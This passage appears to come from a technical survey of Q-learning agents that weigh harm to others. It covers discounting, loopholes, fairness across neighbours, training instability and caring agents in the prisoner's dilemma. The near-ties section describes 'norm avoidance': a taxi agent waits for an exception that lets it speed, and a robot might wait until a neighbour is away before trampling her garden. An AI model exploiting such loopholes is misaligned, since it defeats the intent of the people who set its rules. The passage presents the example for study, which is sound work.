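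Alcaraz's advice on discounting is sounder. In tasks that are sure to end, Alcaraz recommends γ = 1 for Q_V, so that distant violations count in full. Suppose a robot with failed brakes will hit either one fence now or two fences in eight steps' time. With γ = 0.9, the two fences count as 2 × 0.43 = 0.86, less than the one fence now, so the robot chooses to hit the two. With γ = 1, it hits the single fence. Discounting is more harmful under strict priority than in a weighted sum, because even a tiny difference in Q_V overrides the reward. In a task without an end, though, γ = 1 can make the sum of violations infinite. Alcaraz's own experiments don't test the advice, because they used γ = 0.99, at which a violation 60 steps away counts 55% as much as one now.

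### Near-ties and loopholes

The second step only matters if several actions tie on Q_V, and learned estimates almost never tie exactly. If two harmless actions have estimates of −0.001 and −0.002, the agent discards the second one however useful it is. Alcaraz therefore also proposes a tolerance, δ, that keeps every action within δ of the best. In the thesis's example, three actions have these values:

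| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under strict priority the agent picks a, and with δ = 0.3 it picks c. The tolerance applies to each decision separately, so ten decisions could add up to 3 expected violations. Neufeld's earlier agent, on which Alcaraz built, instead kept all actions whose expected violations stayed within a fixed threshold. In the garden, a threshold of 2.5 on the expected cost would rule out the crossing. The robot would then stop switching between routes, but it would never cross, even though the limit allows some harm.

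The two sets of Q-values can also be based on different future actions, as those of the reward network and the cost critic were earlier, and the robot would again wait at the start forever. A similar remedy is to bootstrap both estimates on the action that the two-step rule would choose.

Alcaraz tested the agent with ordinary Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi collects a passenger without speeding, driving on the pavement or making forbidden stops. In the first version, the agent earned 77 out of a possible 79 and learned to avoid violations. On another map, an agent that tolerated one violation took a shortcut across the pavement, while the strict agent did not.

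In a version without a time penalty before the pickup, the taxi waited until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent violated no rule, but it found a way to stop one from applying. Similarly, if a delivery robot's cost function counts a trampled garden only while the neighbour is home to see it, the robot could wait until she goes on holiday and then cross the garden.

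### Several neighbours

When an action affects several people, the designer also has to decide how to combine their losses. Suppose three neighbours start with values of 8, 20 and 30, and the robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Costs to the three | Average cost | Largest cost | Lowest value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5, 0, 0 | 1.67 | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
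| South | 0, 0, 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

Minimising the average cost selects the north route, which puts the whole burden on the neighbour who has least. Minimising the largest cost selects the middle route. Protecting the worst-off person selects the south route, because the neighbour who loses 9 still has 21 left. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues relate this last rule to the philosopher John Rawls, after whom economists name the practice of judging a society by its worst-off member.

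The rules need different kinds of comparison between people. Adding 30 to all of the first neighbour's values leaves every cost unchanged, so the first two rules still choose the same routes. But the lowest value is now 20 on both the north and south routes, so the third rule ranks them equally. The third rule protects the worst-off, so it requires knowing how well off each person is, while the other two only require knowing how much each person loses. All three fail if people's values are in different units. For example, if the first neighbour's values were five times larger, every rule would choose the south route.

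Over many deliveries, the order of the calculation matters too. Suppose that each of two trips harms one person by 4. If the target counts the largest cost at each step, the undiscounted total is 8 whether the same neighbour suffers twice or two neighbours suffer once each. To tell these apart, the robot needs a separate cost critic for each neighbour. It can then compare their predicted totals, or apply a separate limit and multiplier to each:

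λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(Cᵢ − dᵢ))

where Cᵢ is neighbour i's expected total cost. The weight on a neighbour rises only while her own cost is over her own limit. A single limit of 3 on the average would allow the south route every time, with a cost of 9 to one person. Individual limits of 4 would not.

A robot that can vary its route can give everyone a lower average cost than the middle route does. If it goes north on 9 trips out of 14 and south on the other 5, the average costs per trip are 3.2, 0 and 3.2, instead of 4, 4 and 4. Like the restaurant assistant described earlier, a greedy Q-network would need a record of the past in its state to share the burden this way.

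## Why the added term can make learning unstable

All the targets described so far rely on the value estimates eventually settling. The estimates do settle if the cost of each transition is a fixed number, but they may not if the cost term contains one of the network's own estimates or if the designer's software changes the penalty before including it in the target.

### A fixed cost is safe

If every transition has a fixed cost and no cost exceeds some limit, as in the garden, the penalised target, r − λc + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), defines another task with reward r − λc. Q-learning with a table keeps its convergence guarantee because the update is still a contraction: it multiplies the distance between any two sets of value estimates by at most a fixed factor below 1.

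To see why, take two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, whose entries differ by at most 10, and compute the target for the same transition from each. The terms r and λc are the same in both targets, so they cancel:

y₁ − y₂ = γ [ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q₂(s′, a′) ]

The highest entries of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest gap between matching entries. If two Q-tables differ by at most 10 in any entry and γ = 0.9, their targets therefore differ by at most 9. When every entry moves to its expected target, the gap between the tables is at most 9 after one round, 8.1 after two and less than 0.1 after 44. Every starting table converges to the same one, the table of optimal Q-values for the new reward. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, prove how fast tabular Q-learning approaches this table when the agent mostly follows its own estimates and sometimes acts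 at random.

The penalty weight λ does not appear in the factor, so the guarantee holds even for λ = 1,000, but λ does change the size of the values. In the garden with λ = 1, every penalised reward lies between −6 and 9, so every Q-value must lie between −6 / (1 − 0.9) = −60 and 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. Any estimate outside this range is wrong, so the range is a useful check on a training run.

### When a value feeds back into itself

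Now suppose that a designer likes the swapped state of Empathic DQN but wants to use a single network. Writing V(s) for the network's highest Q-value in state s, and w for the weight on the other agent, the target might be

y = r + γV(s′) + wγV(s′_swap)

The right-hand side now contains two estimates. If two tables differ by at most 10, the first estimate can add up to 10γ to the gap between their targets and the second can add up to 10wγ, for a total of at most 10γ(1 + w). The update is therefore guaranteed to contract only if γ(1 + w) is below 1. This requires w to be below about 0.11 when γ = 0.9, and below about 0.01 when γ = 0.99, a common choice in deep Q-learning.

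The worst case is easy to reach. Suppose that both agents stand in identical positions and receive 1 per step forever, so that swapping them changes nothing. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.2, each update computes

V ← 1 + 0.9V + 0.18V = 1 + 1.08V

If the estimate starts at 0, the first three updates raise it to 1, 2.08 and 3.25. It reaches about 574 after 50 updates and 27,500 after 100, and it never stops growing.

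With w = 0.1 the factor is 0.99, and the estimates settle at 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. They should settle at 11, because the learning agent's own rewards are worth 10 and a tenth of the other agent's rewards adds 1. The estimates are too high because the value of the swapped state already includes the value of another swapped state, and so on. This multiplies a reward n steps away by (1 + w)ⁿ, which is about 117 for w = 0.1 and n = 50. At γ = 0.99, a weight of 0.005 nearly doubles the agent's value, from 100 to 198.

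Learning can still be unstable if the swapped value is subtracted instead of added. If positions A and B are each other's swap and both agents stay where they are, the difference between V(A) and V(B) grows by a factor of γ(1 + w) at each update, so one value diverges to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity.

A weighted average does restore the contraction:

y = β [ r + γV(s′) ] + (1 − β)γV(s′_swap)

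The factor is now βγ + (1 − β)γ = γ, whatever the selfishness weight β. But the updates can still converge to the wrong value. Suppose the learning agent receives 1 per step forever, the other agent receives nothing, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.9. The correct average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, but the updates settle at 4.87. This happens because each imagined swap applies the weights again, so which agent started in the good position hardly matters for rewards far in the future.

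### Why Empathic DQN has no such loop

The published version of Empathic DQN, by Bussmann and colleagues, avoids this problem because no target uses the empathic network's own values. The selfish network supplies all the future values and learns by the ordinary rule, which multiplies future values by γ. If the selfish network's values are wrong by at most 2, the future part of the empathic target is wrong by at most 2γ. Once the selfish values settle, the empathic network only has to fit fixed targets.

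The design also makes the selfish network harder to train. The empathic network chooses the robot's actions, so the selfish network has to estimate the value of a selfish policy from data collected under an empathic one. A robot that has learned to keep away from the cat collects little new data on what happens after a collision. If the values are stored in a table, this only slows learning, provided that the robot still tries every action now and then, but in a neural network it can do more damage.

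### The deadly triad

The contraction argument assumes that each entry can change without affecting the others. In a neural network all states share the same weights, so raising the value of one state may raise the value of the next state too, and with it the target. Researchers call the dangerous combination the deadly triad:

- function approximation, which lets an update for one state change the values of others;
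- bootstrapping, which computes targets from those values;
- off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one whose value the agent is learning.

A standard example, due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, has two states and a single shared weight, θ. The network gives the first state a value of θ and the second a value of 2θ. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are 0, so the correct θ is 0. If training uses only transitions from the first state, each update is

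θ ← θ + α(2γθ − θ)

With γ = 0.9 and a step size α of 0.1, θ grows by 8% per update, because raising the first state's value raises its target by nearly twice as much. In a table, the second state would have its own entry, so updating the first state's value would not raise its target. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed sum of rewards, which is 0, so θ would shrink. Training on the second state as often as the agent really visits it would also pull θ back down. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) notes that even two parts of the triad may be enough to cause instability.

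A fixed penalty on the transition would move the correct value of θ but would leave the growth rate at 8%. A swapped state is more dangerous, because the agent uses its value in targets but may never train on it, since it never makes a move from there. Suppose that a single network learns from the weighted average above, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.9. The real state has a value of θ and leads back to itself, the swapped state has a value of 2θ, and all rewards are 0. The target is

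0.8 × 0.9 × θ + 0.2 × 0.9 × 2θ = 1.08θ

so θ grows without limit. The weighted average is therefore safe in a table but not necessarily in a network.

### How often deep Q-networks diverge

The main experimental evidence comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), in which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times on every game. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so they called any larger estimate soft divergence.

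No run produced values that grew without bound, but soft divergence was common, and estimates often climbed above a million before falling back below 100. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs that used one network both to choose and to value the next action, and in 33% of runs where a separate copy chose the action and the network in training valued it. The most stable variants took their next-state values from a target network, as the standard target and Double DQN both do.

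The table gives the share of runs with soft divergence for different settings.

| Setting | Single network | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| One-step targets | 94% | – |
| Ten-step targets | 21% | – |
| Small network | 53% | about 10% |
| Large network | 67% | about 10% |
| Random sampling from memory | 52% | 2% |
| Strong preference for transitions with large errors | 77% | 23% |

The effect of network size surprised the group, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables. The larger networks nevertheless played better.

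Runs with soft divergence usually scored poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well. van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the actions there stayed in roughly the right order even though their values were far too high. An agent with a separate cost critic can choose the wrong action even when its reward values are in the right order. Suppose the robot's reward network inflates every value tenfold and the cost critic is accurate. Crossing the garden then scores 71 − 5 = 66 and going round scores 38.51, so the robot crosses, although it would go round with the correct values. Inflating the rewards tenfold has the same effect on its choice as cutting λ from 1 to 0.1.

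### What target networks and normalisation can guarantee

For a long time, there were few guarantees that even linear Q-learning, which estimates value as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action, would converge. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) gave conditions for convergence, but only for an agent whose behaviour stays the same during training, whereas a deep Q-network's behaviour changes with its estimates.

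Liu and colleagues build on a 2024 proof by Meyn to show that the weights of linear Q-learning stay bounded on average, without a target network or replay memory, if the agent favours actions with high estimated values in a particular way and keeps exploring a little. The weights may still keep moving within the bound, whose size depends on γ and the largest reward, so a very large penalty can weaken the guarantee. The theorem would not cover Empathic DQN's selfish network even if that network were linear, because another network chooses the agent's actions.

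*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the usual explanation of target networks, that they turn a problem with moving targets into a series of ordinary prediction problems. Lee (2026) makes this precise in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*. If the agent could fit each frozen target perfectly before refreshing the target network, it would perform projected value iteration. Lee proves that if this procedure meets a stability condition and the step size is suitable, any sufficiently long interval between refreshes leads to the exact solution, but there is no such guarantee for moderate intervals.

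The stability condition depends on γ, the features, how the world responds to actions, and how often each transition appears in training, but not on the reward. A fixed penalty therefore can't make the condition fail directly, though it may do so indirectly if it changes which states the agent visits and hence what it trains on.

The two-state example doesn't meet the condition. If the agent fits the frozen target perfectly, θ goes from 1 to 1.8, then to 3.24 after the next refresh, and keeps growing. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, a target network slows this divergence but doesn't stop it.

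Truncation, which cuts off estimates outside a permitted range, can stop this instability. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of linear Q-learning with a target network and truncation that is provably stable, apart from the error from using too simple a formula for the values. In the garden, the designer could keep the bootstrapped value between −60 and 90. But if the designer underestimates the worst possible harm, truncation will also cut off correct predictions of that harm.

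Keeping learning stable can also make it slow. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a variant of Q-learning designed to handle errors in its model of the world. In its error bound, each refresh of the target network multiplies the remaining initial error by γ. With γ = 0.99, 37% of the initial error may remain after 100 refreshes. At one refresh every 10,000 steps, the interval that Bussmann and colleagues used, 100 refreshes take a million steps.

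Normalising the signals inside the network is the other common stabiliser, and Gallici and colleagues relied on it to do without a target network. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested their algorithm on 26 Atari games with BatchNorm, which rescales each signal by its average and spread over many transitions. The final score was 4.59 when those statistics came from the current batch, compared with 4.14 for LayerNorm, but scores were poor throughout with running statistics from earlier batches. Current-batch BatchNorm and LayerNorm both scored about 4.67 when the network learned to predict probabilities over a grid of possible values. A designer who adds a penalty of 100 to such a system has to make the grid wide enough to include it.

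Normalisation can also support a target network. *Memory Merge DQN* (2026) builds its target network by merging several recent copies of the trained network. It uses LayerNorm partly because merging copies whose internal signals differ in scale could produce a badly calibrated network.

These studies trained agents on their own rewards, without a term for costs to other agents. Their results apply most directly when the added term is a fixed penalty, because a fixed penalty is just another reward.

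### One large penalty among many small rewards

Tabular Q-learning can handle a penalty of −100 among rewards of 1, as in the cat experiment, but training may become unstable for a network trained on squared errors.

If one transition in 10,000 contains an injury, an injury will appear in about one of every 312 random batches of 32. If ordinary predictions are off by 1 and the injury prediction is off by 100, the injury supplies 100 / (100 + 31), or 76%, of the total pull on the network's weights in that batch. The average squared error jumps from 1 to about 313. Because the weights are shared, this update may also lower the values of harmless moves near the cat, which the next few hundred batches gradually raise again.

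A common remedy is to limit each transition's effect on the update to that of an error of 1. This makes training more stable but can remove most of the harm from the network's estimates. Suppose an action costs 100 once in every 100 times and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is 1. With the limit, the network's estimate settles at about 0.01, a hundredth of the average cost, because at that point 99 downward updates of 0.01 balance one upward update of 1.

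Dividing every reward and penalty by 100 keeps them in proportion and leaves the best policy unchanged. But an ordinary step is then worth 0.01, so small errors in the network can hide the difference between a good route and a slow one. Another option is to sample injuries more often and shrink their updates to compensate. In the Atari experiments, though, strongly prioritizing certain transitions made soft divergence more common, even with such a correction. A cost critic with its own scale avoids both drawbacks but requires a second network.

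### Clipping that makes all penalties equal

Reward clipping also keeps updates small, but if the software clips after subtracting the penalty, trampling the garden counts as −1, the same as an ordinary step, whether the harm is 5 or 500. Crossing the garden is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 and going round it is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 = −1.981, so the robot crosses at any λ.

This error is easy to overlook because changing λ often leaves behaviour the same even when the penalty does reach the target, as the previous section showed. The Q-values are more informative. If a designer doubles λ, repeats the run with the same random seed and gets exactly the same Q-values although harm occurred, the penalty isn't reaching the target.

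The remedy is to clip only the agent's own reward and subtract λc afterwards. This widens the range of values. If λc can be as high as 5 and γ is 0.99, estimates can be as low as −600, so exceeding the old limit of 100 in magnitude no longer indicates soft divergence, and the step size may need to be smaller.

### Cost estimates that change during training

Many designs learn the cost while the agent is learning to avoid it. Each time the cost estimate changes, so does the limit that the Q-values move towards. If the estimated cost of every transition is wrong by at most e, the limit is wrong by at most λe / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, an error of 0.1 per step can shift a Q-value by as much as 10. If the Q-values are stored in a table, they still converge as long as the cost estimates do.

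The risk is greater if the cost estimate depends on the Q-values it helps determine. Suppose that changing the Q-values by 1 can change the estimated cost by up to k. The guaranteed contraction factor then rises from γ to γ + λk. With γ = 0.99, even λk = 0.01 raises it to 1, which removes the guarantee.

In the two methods described earlier that learn such terms, the agent's policy influences the estimates only through the experience the agent collects, so neither method has this direct loop. Senadeera and colleagues calculate the selfishness weight β from the other agent's inferred values and a separate selfish network, and Tong and colleagues use the values of random reward functions.

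The estimates can still be unsteady. In the smallest Pacman maze, Senadeera and colleagues inferred a weight of −14 for the ghost when Pacman wins, with a margin of 18, so even the sign is uncertain. Changes in β can magnify such errors. With the rewards of 50 and −290 for harming the ghost, a change of 0.1 in β changes the mixed reward by 34. If ρ, the measure of which agent is better off, rises from 0 to 0.1, the mixed reward changes by about 8 if the constant c is 1 and about 42 if c is 5. Senadeera and colleagues warn that a high c makes the agent volatile.

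A designer can update the cost estimates at intervals, as Senadeera and colleagues do with the inferred reward weights, which they update on the same schedule as the target networks. The Q-values then have time to adapt, but the agent works with outdated costs between updates. Freezing the estimates permanently would stop these changes, but it would also preserve any errors about places the agent hadn't yet visited.

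### Penalties that go out of date in the replay memory

Tong and colleagues compute the side-effect penalty and the empathy bonus when the agent acts, and store the combined reward in the replay memory. But all the value estimates used to compute these terms start at 0. An agent that smashes a vat in one of the first episodes therefore stores the transition with a penalty of 0, and the network may keep training on that transition long after the agent has learned what the vat was worth.

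Suppose 40% of the stored transitions for one harmful action carry a penalty of 0 and the other 60% carry the current penalty of 5. Minimising the squared error makes the network learn the average, 3, so it underestimates the penalty until new transitions replace the old ones. This takes 500,000 steps if the memory holds 500,000 transitions and gains one per step. Tong and colleagues' agents still learned to rescue people, so outdated penalties did not ultimately prevent this, perhaps because the estimates settled early in such small rooms.

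Senadeera and colleagues avoid the problem. Their memory stores which events occurred in each transition, such as eating a pellet or harming the ghost. Whenever the algorithm samples a transition, it recomputes β and multiplies the events by the latest inferred weights.

Recomputing the penalties takes more computation than storing them. In the method of Tong and colleagues, each sampled transition would need four values from each of the 30 random reward functions, or 120 in all, and the memory would also have to record the other agent's position. Recomputing also means that a sudden change in the cost estimates changes every target at once, whereas a memory of old penalties smooths the change. Recomputing therefore works best when the cost estimates change slowly.

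### Choosing the action whose cost is underestimated

An agent that chooses the action with the lowest estimated harm tends to choose one whose harm it has underestimated. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten errors is −1.54 on average, so the chosen action appears to cost about 3.5. The lowest error averages −0.56 with 2 actions and −1.82 with 18.

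Bootstrapping can then pass the error back to earlier states. If every later state offered ten such actions with fresh errors, and γ were 0.9, the critic's predictions could be too low by 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or almost 14.

Raising λ makes the agent underestimate costs more. Suppose the reward network has errors as large as the cost network's, and the agent maximises Q − λC over ten equally good actions. With λ = 1, it overestimates the chosen action's reward by 1.09 and underestimates its cost by 1.09. With λ = 10, it overestimates the reward by 0.15 and underestimates the cost by 1.53, because the choice then depends almost entirely on the cost estimates and their errors.

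The agent is more likely to correct an underestimate of an action's cost to others than an overestimate. If it underestimates the cost, it will take the action and learn the true cost, but harm someone in the process. An overestimate will lead it to avoid the action, so it may never discover the error.

The split that van Hasselt and colleagues used for rewards in Double DQN also works for costs, with one network choosing the action and another predicting its cost. If their errors were independent, the second network would correctly predict a cost of 5, but the first would still make the same choice. Improving the choice requires reducing the noise. Averaging four independent critics halves the noise, which cuts the underestimate from 1.54 to 0.77 but takes four times the computation. Using the highest of the four estimates is safer still, though it may keep the robot away from harmless routes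 it hasn't explored.

### Finding the cause of a problem

Several of these problems look alike in a graph of the agent's total reward. The table lists more specific symptoms and a test for each.

| Problem | Symptom in the training logs | Test that isolates it | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The swapped value feeds back into itself | Values grow by a steady factor, even in a table | Set w to 0 and see if the growth stops | Take swapped values from a separate selfish network | The agent plans as if it will be selfish later |
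| Deadly triad | Values leave their possible range | Replace the network with a table in a small version of the task | Target network, Double DQN, longer targets, normalisation | Slower learning, more memory, or targets that include random moves |
| Rare large penalty | The error jumps in batches that contain a harm | Record the error separately for harmful transitions, then retrain with a smaller penalty | Divide all rewards and penalties by the same number | Ordinary rewards become harder to tell apart |
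| Clipping after the penalty | No reward in the memory is below −1 | Double λ, keep the random seed and compare the Q-values | Clip only the own reward | A wider range of values |
| Changing cost estimates | Estimated costs of a fixed set of transitions keep moving, and Q-values follow | Freeze the cost estimates and see if the Q-values settle | Update the estimates at intervals | Outdated costs between updates |
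| Outdated penalties | Q-values of harmful actions lag far behind the cost estimates | Recompute the penalties of some stored transitions and compare | Store the events and recompute the penalty when sampling | More computation, and targets that all move together |
| Underestimated costs | Harm exceeds the prediction for the actions the agent chooses | Repeat the comparison with random first actions and see if the gap shrinks | Average several critics | Several times the computation |

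In the last test, the agent should take a random first action and then return to its usual policy. If the critic's predictions are also too low for random actions, the critic is wrong in general and the choice of action is not the main cause.

### Divergence or the wrong policy

*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes divergence as a failure in which the network learns unrealistically high values, which then ruin the policy based on them. But an agent can also do harm with values that are stable and accurate. In that case, a better target network or a smaller step size would only help the agent find the same harmful policy more reliably.

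An estimate outside the range of possible values, such as 400 in the garden with the ordinary penalty, points to divergence. An estimate within the range may still be wrong, so the designer should also run the trained policy and compare its predicted values with the discounted rewards and costs that follow. The target with w = 0.1 fails this check because its estimates settle completely, but at 100, when the correct value based on the two agents' rewards is 11.

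If the predictions are accurate and the behaviour is still bad, the designer can solve a small version of the task exactly, with a table and the same target. If the exact solution shows the same bad behaviour, the designer has to change the target. For example, one robot waits forever because its target adds the neighbour's value at every step. Its estimate of 190 is the correct sum of the numbers in its target, and the robot also waits in the exact solution. The target is also at fault when a robot never finishes because finishing would bring a penalty. If the exact solution delivers the parcel and spares the flowers but the network does neither, the learning is at fault.

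Q-values can also keep changing within their possible range. If the Lagrange multiplier λ oscillates, the Q-values will oscillate with it, which the designer can confirm by holding λ fixed. Other learning agents can have a similar effect, even if the target is sound and the network fits it well.

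## When the other agents are learning too

In the garden example, the neighbour behaved the same way whatever the robot did, so the robot could treat her as part of its environment. If other agents are learning too, the same action in the same state can have a different result a week later, so a value target computed from old experience may be wrong.

### Targets that go out of date

Suppose the neighbour gets tired of replanting her flower beds and starts to lock the garden gate. A robot that tries a locked gate loses one step and is still at the start. If the gate is open with probability q, trying it is worth

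Q(try) = −1 + 0.9 [ 9q + (1 − q)V ]

where V is the value of being at the start, which is either Q(try) or the 3.851 for going round by road, whichever is higher.

In 80% of the attempts in the robot's replay memory, the gate was open. Training on them gives Q(try) a value of about 6.7, so the robot keeps trying the gate. But the neighbour now always locks it, so trying it is worth only −1 + 0.9 × 3.851 = 2.466. The estimate drops below 3.851 only when fewer than 30% of the stored attempts had an open gate, which requires replacing about 63% of them. Once the robot takes the road instead, the neighbour may stop locking the gate, and the memory will be out of date again.

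Cost estimates go out of date too, and updating them doesn't always help. If the robot tramples the garden so often that the neighbour gives up on it and sits indoors, the cost to her of each further crossing is small. A robot with an accurate estimate of the current cost could then cross freely, because she has adapted to the harm.

The convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning assumes that each action in each state leads to each reward and next state with a fixed probability. When the other agents are learning too, the update is still a contraction at each moment, but it moves the estimates towards the best values for the other agents' current policies, which keep changing. If these values shift by at most m in each round of updates, the error after a round is at most γ times the old error plus m. In the long run, the error can be as large as m / (1 − γ), so small shifts add up just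 as small errors in the cost estimates do.

If the other agents eventually stop changing, a table of Q-values can still become accurate, but agents that learn in response to each other may never stop changing. In a fixed environment, some optimal policy always picks one definite action in each state, and all optimal policies have the same value. Neither guarantee carries over to several learners. There may be no stable outcome in which they all follow the same policy and pick one definite action in each state, or there may be several stable outcomes that are good for different agents.

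A smaller replay memory discards transitions from old behaviour sooner, but consecutive transitions then dominate the training batches again. Another remedy is to give the Q-network the other agent's action as an extra input. Trying a locked gate and trying an open one then have separate values, and neither becomes wrong just because the neighbour locks the gate more or less often. However, the robot still has to predict whether the gate will be locked, and in a longer task the bootstrapped part of the target still depends on what she will do later.

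### A prisoner's dilemma between agents that care

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish agents get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Now suppose each agent adds w times the other's payoff to its own reward:

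| This agent | Other agent | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Reward with care | With w = 0.5 | With w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3w | 4.5 | 6 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 5w | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 + w | 1.5 | 2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3. Against a defector, it is better if 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. So whatever the other agent does, the agent should defect if w is below 1/4 and cooperate if w is above 2/3. Game theorists call such a choice dominant.

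When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. Suppose two Q-learners with w = 0.5 both start by defecting. Each learns that against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5, so both switch to cooperating. Each then learns that against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 4.5, so both switch back. They can repeat this cycle forever. If one happens to switch sooner, they settle with one cooperating and the other defecting, and it is a matter of chance which one defects and gets the 5.

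There is also a balanced outcome in which each agent cooperates with probability 2/3, which makes both actions worth 3.83. A greedy Q-network can't play this mixture, for the same reason it couldn't cross the garden half the time. A designer who raises w gradually from 0 will therefore see unsteady behaviour before reliable cooperation.

When w is above 2/3, an agent cooperates even with a selfish partner, which then gets 5 every round while the agent gets 0. Cooperating is still the better choice by the agent's own target. With w = 1, it is worth 5 to the agent, while defecting is worth only 2. It also raises the two agents' total from 2 to 5. But the cooperating agent bears the whole loss, and a selfish partner that learns will learn to keep defecting.

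### Predicting a partner without valuing its welfare

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would cooperate without any such weight if they understood each other better, using the same four payoffs over 100 rounds. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this game, that amounts to maximising the expected payoff. If the agent is learning about its partner, actions that reveal more about the partner also get a bonus.

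Each agent divides its weight between its own payoff and its partner's. If the partner's share is 20%, w is 1/4, and if it is 40%, w is 2/3. A separate module uses the partner's moves to estimate how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it returns cooperation, how consistent it is and how much weight it gives to others.

Pairs of selfish agents practically never cooperated. When both had the prediction module, mutual cooperation was still zero, and both defected in 96% of rounds. When both had the module and also gave their partner a 60% weight, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. But when one of these caring agents met a selfish one, the caring agent earned 4.99 less per round. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but cooperated anyway, because it could not lower the fixed weight it gave its partner.

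Prediction alone failed because these agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round a selfish agent does best to defect whatever it predicts. Looking further ahead can change this if the partner reciprocates. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the other player's last move. With γ = 0.9, a selfish agent facing tit-for-tat gets 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 by always cooperating, about 26 by alternating and 14 by always defecting. A selfish Q-learner that includes the last moves in its state could therefore learn to cooperate.

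Albarracin and colleagues found a similar effect in agents that gave their partner a share of 30%. Against tit-for-tat, these agents cooperated in 47% of rounds when they looked one round ahead and in 95% when they looked two ahead. But when one agent looked three rounds ahead and its partner, with the same share, looked only one ahead, mutual cooperation fell from 20% to 14%, because cooperating now did little to make the partner cooperate later.

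When both agents had the same share, mutual cooperation rose from 20% at a share of 30% to 53% at 40%, 83% at 50% and 99% at 70%. The rise is gradual because the agents choose partly at random, but it is steepest around a share of 40% (w = 2/3), the boundary that the payoffs predict. The results are less clear when the shares differ. With the partner's share fixed at 70% and no learning about it, mutual cooperation was 73% at a share of 25% in one set of runs, but 12% at a share of 30% in another. The 12% fits the payoffs better, since an agent with a share below 40% does better by defecting against a cooperator.

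### Care that includes the other's care

In these examples, each agent counts the other's payoff. It may seem more generous to count the other's total satisfaction, U, which includes what the other gains from caring:

U₁ = r₁ + wU₂

U₂ = r₂ + wU₁

This definition is circular, because U₁ depends on U₂, which depends on U₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U₁ = (r₁ + wr₂) / (1 − w²)

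If both agents receive 3, each U is 6 with w = 0.5, 30 with w = 0.9 and 300 with w = 0.99. U grows without limit as w approaches 1. With w = 1.1, the formula gives −30, even though both agents had good outcomes. Agents that repeatedly update their estimates from each other's would not arrive at −30, because their estimates would keep growing.

For two agents with w below 1, the circularity doesn't change which action is best, because it multiplies r₁ + wr₂ by the same number for every action. It does make the values larger, which can cause trouble for a neural network. With three or more agents, it also changes the weights. If three agents each give a weight of 0.3 to the satisfaction of each of the others, solving the equations gives the others' rewards a weight of 0.43 relative to the agent's own, because the first agent's concern for the second includes the second's concern for the third.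 The values also grow without limit at a smaller w, as it approaches 1/2 with three agents and 1/4 with five.

A designer can avoid all this by counting only the rewards that each agent receives for itself:

y₁ = r₁ + wr₂ + γ maxₐ′ Q̂₁(s′, a′)

With w = 0.99 and a reward of 3 each, the combined reward is 5.97, and nothing special happens at w = 1.

### Inequity aversion

Caring about differences between agents is an alternative to caring about their totals. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, using a model of fairness that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had published in 1999. As Mohamed and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps a running sum of every agent's recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. Its own reward becomes

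uᵢ = rᵢ − a × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − b × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

An agent that others are not ahead of counts as 0 in the first average, and the second works the same way.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 5b, which is less than the 3 for cooperating if b is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector brings −5a, which is always worse than the payoff of 1 for defecting. An agent with b above 0.4 therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so a selfish partner can't exploit it for long. But if two such agents start by defecting, neither has a reason to stop, whereas two agents with w above 2/3 would both switch to cooperating.

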